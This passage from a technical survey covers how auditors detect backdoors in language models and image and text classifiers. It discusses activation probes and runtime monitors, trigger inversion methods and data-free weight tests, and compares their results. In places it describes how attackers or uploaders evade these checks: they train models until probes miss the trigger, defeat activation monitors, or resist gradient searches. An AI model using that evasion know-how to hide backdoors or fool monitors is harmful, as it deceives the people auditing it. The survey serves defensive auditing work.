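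Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a probe trained on a different backdoor from the one it had to detect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the ten features that changed most when they backdoored a model to comply with harmful requests, and trained a classifier on those features. The classifier's average AUC across all the backdoors was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. An auditor could use the same method by planting a backdoor of their own, if someone has published a sparse autoencoder for the model.

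However, the approach has a gap. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. When a prompt was dated 2027, the model favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions, such as which country has the best intelligence agency. The features that several other backdoors shared were not strongly active in this one.

### Steering is a different test

Researchers also use directions like w to change a model's behavior. This is called steering, and it replaces h with h + αw while the model runs. If w controlled the backdoor, steering with a large enough α of the right sign should turn the backdoor off.

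In *Ghost Hunt*, posted on LessWrong on November 24, 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were thinking of auditors who have to check models like the more than 9,000 on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, and that person could have added a backdoor at the same time. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger.

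Mahmoud and colleagues found that pushing activations one way along their own probe direction produced the payload on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Pushing the other way on triggered prompts was less effective, reducing the attack success rate by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors.

These failures are a good reason not to rely on the direction to turn the backdoor off, but a probe could still work as a detector. Suppose a trigger changes two of the numbers in h from 0 to 1, and the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second number separates triggered prompts from clean ones perfectly, even though setting that number back to 0 has no effect on the payload.

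Something like this happens in real models. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% before. A probe placed where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The strength at which a vector is added also matters. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

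Mahmoud and colleagues used probes to score triggered prompts, which directly tests whether the probes detect them. Their AUCs are therefore stronger evidence against the generic yes/no probe than any of the steering results.

### What a probe shows on 10,000 ordinary prompts

Both studies built probes without using the trigger they were meant to catch, but every test of those probes used triggered prompts. The studies therefore don't show that an auditor can test a downloaded model without the trigger.

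Suppose Khilar's capital-city model, with its trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", is on a hub. An auditor downloads it, builds a probe from yes/no questions and scores 10,000 ordinary prompts. None of them contains the phrase, so the backdoor never activates and the probe has nothing to detect. The scores still vary, so the auditor could flag the top 1%, but that would produce 100 flags for a clean model too. Ten million prompts would be no better unless one contained the phrase.

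The same is true of a probe that works perfectly. Anthropic's AUC of 0.993 compares triggered and untriggered prompts within one backdoored model. An auditor would want the probability that the probe scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one, which this AUC doesn't measure. Anthropic did distinguish its sleeper agent from the original Claude 2, but only by giving both models prompts from "2024".

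Some triggers are easier to hit by accident. An auditor who varied the date in the test prompts might well have set off Anthropic's sleeper agent, and prompts on many subjects might set off a backdoor that responds to a topic. Varied prompts are therefore worth trying, but they are unlikely to include an arbitrary four-token phrase. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that substitute data can't effectively capture unknown backdoors, however large and diverse it is. An auditor could also run the probe on a candidate trigger recovered by other means, but Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers only from toy backdoors, not in more realistic settings.

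### STRIP and ConfGuard

Other detectors that judge inputs while a model is running have the same limitation. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, blends each incoming picture with a number of clean ones and has the model classify every blend. An ordinary stop sign becomes hard to recognize under another picture, so the model's predictions vary and it is less sure of them. If the stop sign has the trigger sticker on it, the model keeps answering "speed limit" with confidence, because the sticker outweighs everything else in the blend. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

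H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. It averages H over the blends and flags inputs with an unusually low average. The user needs some clean pictures and has to run the model once per blend.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that methods like this suit classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs, and that the repeated runs make them slow for language models. Their detector instead monitors the model's output and stops the model if ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

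Wang and colleagues reason that a backdoored model has been trained on its payload far more often than on any ordinary answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model goes through the set three times, it trains on the same target text 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. It memorizes the target and reproduces it with near certainty, while ordinary text regularly reaches points where several continuations are plausible. They tested ConfGuard with five attacks on three language models. It caught nearly all triggered inputs in most cases and raised very few false alarms.

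The main payload in these tests was a fixed command that downloads a program and runs it. A payload that changes with the request would be harder to catch. Bulut's coding model writes a different program for each task and changes only the host the program contacts, so its output may not contain ten near-certain tokens in a row. The wrong answer "Quito" is too short to satisfy the rule.

Run-time detectors did not fit TrojAI's main task of judging finished models. Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the program's two main strategies for detecting backdoors, and discuss linear probing as part of their work on interpreting them. But they recommend run-time filtering, continuous monitoring, and checks on where models came from to organizations that use AI models.

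### Installing a probe as a monitor

Someone who has decided to use a downloaded model can follow that recommendation by having a probe score each request as it comes in. Because the probe reads the prompt, it can block a suspicious request before the model writes its first token, whereas ConfGuard needs ten output tokens. An alarm is also evidence of a backdoor. If the alarm is genuine, the flagged prompt contains the trigger, and the auditor can find it by removing pieces of the prompt and watching when the model's behavior changes.

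The auditor can set the threshold without any triggered prompts, by scoring a large sample of ordinary requests and choosing a value that few of them exceed. Because triggered requests are probably very rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If the rate is one in 1,000 and one request in a million is triggered, a million requests would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. Someone has to review the flagged requests, or users will occasionally have ordinary requests refused.

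The ordinary sample should include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes for a related problem, in which an AI agent reads a web page or other tool output containing hidden instructions. Earlier work had reported AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for these probes in long agent runs. But simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far along it was, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation without using the activations. Standard probes also flagged most of the harmless test cases that closely matched the attacks. A backdoor probe built from questions about danger could easily react to any prompt about danger, so its false positive rate on recipes and emails may be misleading.

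The share of triggered requests that the probe would catch is much harder to estimate. The auditor can plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and measure how well the probe detects it, but the wide range of Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggests that success on one backdoor does little to predict success on another. The uploader also controls the training and can read Anthropic's public recipe, so they can train the model until its activations no longer reveal the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by McGuinness and colleagues in which language models learned to evade activation monitors they had not been trained against. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* uses a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, and reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor itself.

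If the base model is available, the auditor can add a monitor that doesn't require guessing the payload. *Watch the Weights* proposes WeightWatch, which looks for behaviors that fine-tuning introduced and then monitors for them, without the fine-tuning data.

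## Trigger inversion in classifiers: detectors that need a few clean inputs

An auditor who can't wait for a trigger to arrive can search for one by trigger inversion. For each class in a classifier, the auditor looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign a few clean inputs from other classes to that class when the pattern is applied to them.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) describes the method that most later inversion methods build on. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut: making a clean model label every stop sign as a speed limit requires changing many pixels, but in a backdoored model a sticker is enough. The smallest change that sends all pictures to the attacker's target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change any other class requires.

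Neural Cleanse measures these changes as follows:

1. Pick a label t and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Set up a pattern Δ and a mask m, and paste them onto each clean picture x as in BadNets, which gives x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ. Unlike the BadNets mask, this one can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, so an optimizer can adjust it gradually.
3. Use gradients to find the m and Δ that minimize the following quantity over the clean pictures:

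   ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives t a low probability. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers. The search adjusts the weight λ so that the model assigns label t to more than 99% of the pictures.
4. Record the mask's size and repeat the search for every other label.
5. Check whether any label has an abnormally small mask.

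The last step uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute it, take the median of the mask sizes, find how far each size is from that median, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

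Suppose a ten-class model gives masks of size 100, 104, 96, 110, 92, 101, 99, 107, 95 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 4.5, 3.5, 10.5, 7.5, 1.5, 0.5, 7.5, 4.5 and 79.5, and their median is 4.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 6.67, so the last label has an index of 79.5/6.67, or 11.9, and the auditor flags it. The next most unusual label, with a mask of 110, has an index of 1.6. The last label is less than three standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

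Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts, covering handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The most unusual label had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged labels that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 in a model that recognizes 1,283 faces.

In the four BadNets models, the recovered patterns resembled the real triggers and appeared in the right place, but were somewhat smaller because the search drops any pixel the backdoor doesn't need. The other two models came from an attack that uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. For one of them, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered pattern covered only 311, in a different part of the picture. All the recovered patterns, including this one, had success rates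 above 97.5%. A pattern that an auditor recovers can therefore set off the backdoor but may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

### How many clean inputs, and where to get them

The main Neural Cleanse experiments used each model's training pictures. When Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated them with half of the test set instead, the method still separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. For a model that recognizes 65 faces, half the test set was 325 pictures, or five per person. Later image methods need similar numbers, typically 10 to 20 pictures per class.

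An auditor can get that many without the uploader's help, by using the class names in the configuration file to look for matching pictures in public datasets or take new photographs. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, suggest gathering them from the internet. A ten-class model needs at most 200 pictures at this rate. A 1,000-class model may need 20,000, so a ready-made collection such as ImageNet is the practical choice. If the class names are missing, the auditor can let the model sort pictures of roughly the right kind. (Some detectors use synthetic inputs instead.)

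The auditor's pictures will probably differ from the training data, perhaps in lighting, sharpness or cropping. The half-test-set experiment gives little evidence about the effect of such differences, because its pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. A robust trigger should still work on unfamiliar pictures, which keeps the target label's mask small. But the model may classify these pictures with less confidence, so that smaller changes can move them into other classes. That would shrink the other masks and make the backdoored label stand out less. Unfamiliar pictures can also cause a false alarm if they all happen to shift the model's scores toward one class.

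Before searching for a trigger, the auditor can measure the model's accuracy on the collected pictures. If it is far below what the uploader reports, the pictures are unsuitable or the auditor is preparing them wrongly, for instance by scaling the pixels to the wrong range. Repeating the search with pictures from a second source also helps, since a planted trigger should give a small mask for the same label both times.

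### When there are too many labels to search

Each label requires its own search, so the time grows with the number of labels. The face model with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label on one GPU, or 5.2 hours in total. Larger networks take longer for each label. A face model with 2,622 labels could take up to 17 days, and Yu, Yin and colleagues put the time for a 250-class model at more than eight days.

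Some backdoors require even more searches. If the sticker affects only stop signs, a search for a pattern that works on every kind of sign may miss it, so the auditor has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. That takes 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000 classes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the running time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 by pausing all the searches early and resuming only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks, plus 100 random labels to estimate the median. However, the target label may not have the smallest mask early on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. The true target had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% of them after a short warm-up, compared with about 90% by the end of the search.

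Their method, K-Arm, keeps every label as a candidate. It is based on the problem of a gambler who divides a limited number of plays among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. After two rounds of optimization on every label, K-Arm works on one label at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the label with the best score, which depends on how small the mask is and how fast it has been shrinking. In the other 30% it picks at random, so a label that started badly can still be optimized further.

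K-Arm also uses a quick test to remove unpromising labels before the search. Training on triggered pictures links the target label to the ordinary contents of those pictures, so the target's score tends to be fairly high even on clean pictures from other classes. K-Arm keeps a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean pictures. This reduced the 1,000 labels of ImageNet models to about 20.

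Small patterns can work like triggers even in clean models. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) attributes hundreds of false alarms in TrojAI to them. To deal with these patterns, K-Arm also searches for a trigger in the opposite direction between a pair of classes. Two naturally similar classes are easy to confuse in both directions, while a planted backdoor usually makes only one direction easy.

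On patch backdoors from TrojAI's second round, basic K-Arm classified 76% of models correctly and took 33 minutes per model. Removing unpromising labels cut the time to a little over two minutes, with 75% accuracy. Adding the search in the opposite direction raised accuracy to 89% and took just under six minutes. Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours per model. K-Arm was also tested on 14 ImageNet models, half of which had backdoors affecting all classes. It classified all 14 correctly, in under four minutes each. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and classified 71% correctly.

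K-Arm flags a model if the smallest mask it finds is below a fixed size, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, so a model with a different picture size or task may need a new threshold. An attacker can also weaken K-Arm by training the model to keep the target class's scores low on clean pictures. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, this lowered K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, though it also lowered the models' clean accuracy from 80% to 71%.

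### Triggers that are large or change with the picture

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, so it can miss a large trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this by enlarging a white square on traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. When the square was larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the picture, the anomaly index fell below 2, the cutoff for detection. The method could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in the 1,283-face model but only 18% in the ten-digit model, because making a model classify every face as one particular person takes a larger mask.

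People would probably notice a patch that large. A color filter is less conspicuous, although it changes every pixel. Other attacks bend the picture slightly or use a small neural network to generate a different trigger for each picture. No single mask and pattern reproduces these triggers.

FeatureRE, the method of Wang, Mei and colleagues, looks for what such triggers have in common inside the network. A filter changes a dark picture and a bright one differently, but the model has to recognize the filter in both, so some activations should take similar values whenever the trigger is present. FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part A, which turns pictures into activations, and a second part B, which turns activations into class scores. It then searches for a transformation F of the whole picture and a mask m over the activations that minimize

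ℓ(t, B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ v))

where a is the activations of a clean picture and v is the average activations of the transformed pictures. F is itself a neural network, so it can represent a filter or a distortion as well as a patch. Three limits keep the search from finding something meaningless. The transformed picture must resemble the original, the masked activations must vary little from one transformed picture to the next, and the mask must be small. FeatureRE flags the model if the reconstructed activations send more than 80% of pictures to the target.

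FeatureRE correctly identified models as clean or backdoored 93% of the time on average, across four image datasets and seven kinds of attack, including filters, distortions and image-specific triggers. But it searches pairs of classes and trains a network for each pair, so it is a poor choice for a model with hundreds of classes.

K-Arm's quick test can also help with picture-specific triggers, because it checks the model's scores on clean pictures without reconstructing a trigger. It detected all the backdoored models in a small test with four on CIFAR-10 and four on traffic signs, and flagged none of the clean ones.

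### Several triggers or several targets

The anomaly index relies on most labels being clean. If six of the ten masks in the earlier example had a size of about 20, the median would also be close to 20, and none of the six would stand out. In practice the index fails sooner. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted separate backdoors for several labels in one model, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of 43 traffic signs or 3 of 10 digits were targeted. The search still recovered the right trigger for every targeted label, so an auditor who looks at the recovered patterns might notice several small, compact patches that the index does not flag.

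An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same label. In another traffic-sign model, nine white squares in different positions all led to one class, and a single search found only one of them. Finding one is enough to reject the model but not to repair it, because the other eight still work. Wang, Yao and colleagues had to search and retrain three times to bring the success rate of every square below 5%.

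Some attacks are designed to make the search fail. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, which TrojAI researchers developed to understand why inversion works. An ordinary backdoor tolerates small changes to its trigger, so an approximate pattern already has some effect, and the search can follow gradients toward a better one. GRASP trains the model to respond only to a closer match. An uploader can use the same method to hide a backdoor from gradient-based searches without making it less effective.

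### Text classifiers

The same search fails on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. A model such as BERT has 30,522 tokens and represents each as a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding. Almost all lists of 768 numbers correspond to no token. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) gives an example from TrojAI, a model with the trigger "immensity". An optimizer found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", did so on only 25%.

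Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, steer the search toward real tokens. Their method, DBS, represents each position in the trigger as a weighted mix of all tokens. Token j gets the weight

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/T)

where the optimizer adjusts the numbers w, and T is a "temperature". With three tokens and w = (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is a mixture. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 0.99, which is practically a real token.

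DBS starts with a high temperature, because a search that starts low gets stuck on tokens that have little effect. It halves the temperature whenever the current mixture reliably produces the target label. If the mixture stops working, DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise to w. With 20 clean texts, it classified 95% of hidden models correctly in a TrojAI sentiment round, 92% in a round on finding names in text, and 91% in a question-answering round. It took three to ten minutes per model.

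DBS flags a model if the lowest loss its search reaches is below a threshold. The anomaly index can't identify a backdoor in a sentiment classifier with two labels, because the median is halfway between the two trigger sizes and both labels always get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Shen and colleagues chose the threshold for each task using a quarter of TrojAI's labelled practice models. An auditor with one suspect model could instead set the threshold by fine-tuning a few clean classifiers for the same task and checking how low a loss the search reaches on them.

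A long trigger phrase is harder to recover exactly, so PICCOLO searches over whole words and lists those likely to be in the trigger instead of the exact phrase. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, because a backdoored model often reacts strongly to a few words of its trigger phrase even when the rest is missing. Liu and colleagues designed PICCOLO for someone who has downloaded a classifier and has up to 20 clean sentences per class. PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

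Those models included some whose trigger is a sentence structure or a style of paraphrase. A search for words can find these triggers because they tend to contain typical words. For example, one attack rewrites sentences to begin with clauses such as "when you" or "if it". DBS also reached 95% and 100% accuracy on these two types, in sets of 40 models. Its accuracy dropped to 87.5% on an attack that trains the model to ignore incomplete versions of its trigger phrase, which removes the partial effects that guide the search. Shen and colleagues chose the thresholds for these three tests after seeing the scores, so accuracy in a real audit is likely to be somewhat lower.

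### Results in TrojAI

Inversion was one of the more successful approaches in TrojAI. The table shows the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for three teams, from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International, with a dash where they list no result. Purdue's team developed K-Arm, PICCOLO and DBS.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
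| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
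| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Text "summary" round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Purdue's scores stayed at 0.90 or above across very different tasks, but the team had to redesign its search for each one. For example, an object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box, so the search has to consider both which box to change and which label to produce. Older scanners adapted to this task took an average of 50 hours per model, far over the ten-minute limit. Purdue's ODSCAN starts by trying to change every box, then concentrates on those that respond most, and it restricts the trigger to polygon shapes. It finishes in a few hundred seconds.

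An auditor may not do as well as these scores suggest, because the teams had clean examples for each model and labelled practice models for tuning their detectors. One of SRI's image detectors also used a classifier trained on the recovered triggers, and its accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in labelled models. The March 2021 text round was unusually easy for detectors that learn from examples because its practice and hidden models shared many triggers, as Liu and colleagues point out. That may be why Indiana's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.79 in the next round. Purdue's K-Arm and PICCOLO use labelled models only to choose settings, so their results are a better guide for an auditor with a single downloaded classifier.

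## Detectors for classifiers that need no data

Clean pictures are hard to collect for some classifiers. *FreeEagle* gives the example of one that diagnoses a rare disease, for which few people outside a hospital could find suitable images. Several detectors can examine such a model without any pictures. They all rely on a side effect of planting a backdoor: the model becomes too likely to choose the attacker's target class.

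Let h be the activations that enter a classifier's last layer. The layer gives class i the score

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the row of weights for class i, and bᵢ is a single number called its bias. Putting the sticker on a stop sign changes the activations from h to h + δ. The model then answers "speed limit", the target class t, only if t outscores every other class j:

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

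The first term comes from the picture. When j is "stop sign", this term is negative because the picture shows a stop sign, so the sticker and the biases have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by making w_t longer, turning it toward δ or raising b_t. Each change tends to make the last layer assign more activations to the target class, including ones unrelated to the sticker, so random activations should be assigned to that class too often. Training could also leave the last layer unchanged and make the earlier layers produce a stronger δ, which an attacker can exploit.

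### An outlier test on the last layer

The simplest test, from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, uses only arithmetic on the model file. The auditor adds up each class's row of weights in the last layer and checks whether one sum is far larger than the others.

Yu, Fang and colleagues explain why the target's sum should be large. Each time training shows the network a triggered picture, it changes the target's row by

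η(1 − p_t)(h + δ)

where η is the step size and p_t is the probability the network currently gives the target. In many networks the activations entering the last layer can't be negative, so this step never lowers a weight in the target's row. Every class gets similar increases from its own pictures, but the target also gets them from poisoned pictures of other classes. The increases are large at first, when p_t is close to 0.

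The test uses Dixon's Q, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample, to decide whether the largest sum is abnormal. Q is the gap between the largest value and the next largest, divided by the full range. Suppose a six-class model has row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The gap is 1.8 and the range is 2.1, so Q is 0.86. The 95% critical value for six numbers is 0.625, so the auditor flags the class with the sum of 3.0. If its sum had been 1.5, Q would have been 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which is too low to flag. The test is useless for a two-class classifier, because the gap equals the range and Q is always 1.

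A backdoor doesn't always raise the row sum. Yu, Fang and colleagues looked at the last layers of several backdoored CIFAR-10 models with different architectures and attacks. In some, the target class's weights were clearly higher than those of other classes. In a ResNet-18 whose trigger was a faint image blended over the whole picture, the target's weights weren't clearly higher, but its bias was the largest. In two other models, the target's row had an unusually long tail of low weights, which pulls the sum down.

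Their own detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several statistics of the weights and biases. It detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models and flagged 0.95% of clean ones. It depends on other models for its settings, whereas Dixon's test comes with a table of critical values.

### HTell

HTell, the detector that Yu, Yin and colleagues proposed in May 2026, avoids choosing among these statistics. It feeds random vectors, or probes, into the model's head and counts how strongly the head responds with each class. (The head is the last layer, or the last few in some architectures. These probes are inputs, unlike the activation probes used to monitor language models.) The steps are:

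1. Run 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers and note the range of the activations that come out.
2. If they are never negative, draw each number in a probe evenly from between 0 and 1. If they can be negative, draw it from a normal distribution centered on 0, with a standard deviation at least a third of the largest activation.
3. Feed N such probes into the head and convert the scores for each into probabilities. Let pₙᵢ be the probability of class i on probe n.
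4. Average the probabilities for each class:

   rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ

5. Flag the model if the largest rᵢ is above a threshold, and name that class as the target.

When the head is a single layer, class i's average score is half its row sum plus its bias, because a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 averages ½. In the six-class example, with the biases at 0, the average scores are 1.5 for the suspicious class and about 0.5 for the rest. Turning these scores into probabilities gives the suspicious class 0.35, about twice the 0.17 it would get if all six classes were equal. But HTell also responds to a raised bias and to a row of weights with a large norm, which makes a class's score vary more from one probe to the next. If the probes are centered on 0, the row sum no longer affects the average score, and HTell responds only to the bias and this variation.

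That explains why HTell can work where the row sums look normal, and why the choice of probes matters. For EfficientNet models, HTell caught 62.5% of backdoored models and flagged 10% of clean ones with evenly distributed probes, but caught 96.8% and flagged no clean ones with normally distributed probes. For ResNet-18 models, evenly distributed probes worked better. For one architecture, PreactResNet-18, HTell replaces the average with the square root of the summed squares of the probabilities, which gives more weight to a class that the model predicts with near certainty on a few probes.

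Yu, Yin and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones, covering 14 architectures, 21 attacks and four image collections with up to 200 classes. In the main part of this benchmark, which had 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and named the right target class. It also flagged nine of the clean models (2.11%). It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model on a desktop graphics card. In a smaller test on a Raspberry Pi, it took 83 milliseconds.

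The remaining models had backdoors that are harder to detect. HTell caught all 64 models from an attack that edits a finished model's weights directly. It also caught 87 of the 88 models from two other attacks. One of these, LOTUS, divides the pictures into groups and gives each group a different trigger, while the other adapts its patches to keep activations from separating. The row-sum test caught 43 of the 44 models with adapted patches but only 6 of the 44 with LOTUS.

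In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger causes inputs from each class to be classified as a different class, so no single class attracts too many probes. For these models, the auditor compares the whole list of averages with the typical list from clean models. This method detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones, but it can't identify a target class.

HTell needs no images, but it does need other models to choose the probes, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks for this purpose. They set the threshold to catch as many backdoored models as possible while flagging under 5% of clean ones. An auditor would have to repeat this work for a new architecture, which the researchers acknowledge can be difficult.

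An easier option is to rank the suspect among other people's models, which requires no threshold. In one experiment, Yu, Yin and colleagues sorted a mix of clean and backdoored models by their largest rᵢ, and the backdoored ones ranked near the top even when they made up half of the collection. An auditor could download other classifiers with the same architecture and classes and see where the suspect ranks. This works for popular combinations, such as a ResNet trained on a standard dataset, but there may be no comparable models for a classifier of a rare disease.

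### MM-BD

HTell's probes skip most of the network. MM-BD, one of the detectors that Yu, Yin and colleagues compared with it, searches for inputs to the whole network instead. For each class c, it looks for the input x that maximizes the margin

z_c(x) − max_{j≠c} z_j(x)

which is the gap between the class's score and the best score of any other class. If an input gives three classes the scores 9, 4 and 2, the margin for the first is 5. The search begins with random noise and uses gradients to increase the margin. An auditor repeats it for every class and checks whether one class reaches a far larger margin than the rest.

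Neural Cleanse also searches once per class, but it looks for a small change to real pictures. MM-BD's inputs can be any pattern, so it doesn't require the trigger to be small or to have a particular shape. The inequality above gives a reason to expect a large margin. A trigger has to overcome strong evidence for the correct class in every picture, so the target's score must be able to rise far above the others. An input with strong evidence for the target and none for any other class should then produce an extreme margin.

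In tests by Yu, Yin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, MM-BD caught 88% of the backdoors in one architecture but only 6% in another, where it also flagged half of the clean models. Searching the full network takes at least an hour and a half for a large vision transformer with 200 classes.

### FreeEagle and BARBIE

Like FeatureRE, FreeEagle and BARBIE split the network into two parts, but they use gradients to construct the activations they feed into the second part instead of starting from real pictures. This is faster than optimizing through the whole network, and it doesn't require guessing what a trigger looks like in pixels.

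For each class k, FreeEagle searches for activations that maximize the probability of k. It then sets that probability to zero and looks for outliers among the remaining probabilities. If the activations that maximize the probability of "stop sign" also give "speed limit" an unusually high probability, that suggests a backdoor from "stop sign" to "speed limit".

Checking pairs of classes is useful because some backdoors affect only one source class. To plant one, an attacker adds stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits to the training data, plus "cover" pictures of other signs with the same sticker and their correct labels. The cover pictures teach the network to ignore the sticker except on stop signs. This weakens the connection between the sticker and the target class, so a detector looking for one pattern that works on every picture can miss the backdoor. FreeEagle checks every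 pair of classes, which is feasible because it uses only the later layers.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, measure how strongly one set of activations dominates another. Let v_b and v_k be activations that the second part of the network, f_c, assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest share of v_k that changes the answer from b to k:

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which f_c((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k

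For example, suppose v_b gives class b a score of 6 and class k a score of 0, v_k gives them 0 and 4, and scores mix linearly. The mixture (1 − β)v_b + βv_k then gives class b a score of 6(1 − β) and class k a score of 4β. Class k wins once β exceeds 0.6, so the relative competition score is 0.6. A high relative competition score means that v_b is hard to override.

Zhang and colleagues first computed these scores with real pictures, using pictures containing the trigger to represent the target class in backdoored models. The average score was about 0.5 in a clean CIFAR-10 model. It was 0.65 for the target class of an ordinary patch backdoor, because the trigger's activations dominated everything else. When the trigger changed from picture to picture, the target class's average fell to 0.17, so both unusually high and unusually low averages are suspicious.

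An auditor has no pictures containing the trigger, so BARBIE constructs two sets of activations for each class. One approximates the activations of a normal model, and the other is meant to exaggerate whatever is abnormal in a backdoored one. BARBIE computes several indicators from their competition scores and flags a model whose indicators fall outside the range for clean models. This detector therefore also needs some clean models to set that range, but no backdoored ones.

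Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE caught more backdoored models than seven other methods, with fewer false positives, in tests on more than 10,000 models. *FreeEagle* reports beating some detectors that use clean images. Yu, Yin and colleagues got quite different results when they ran each method's official code on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, adjusting the thresholds for each combination of architecture and image dataset.

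| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-sum outlier test | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |

A catch counted only if the detector named the correct target class, except for BARBIE, which doesn't name one. Researchers who compare their own method with others nearly always find that theirs wins, so the exact ranking deserves some suspicion. But BARBIE's false positives are hard to dismiss. Yu, Yin and colleagues think the main reason for them is that their clean models were trained from scratch with many different random starting points, which makes the models differ more from one another. If so, a detector can wrongly flag even clean models that someone else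 trained in the ordinary way.

### Hiding the backdoor from the last layer

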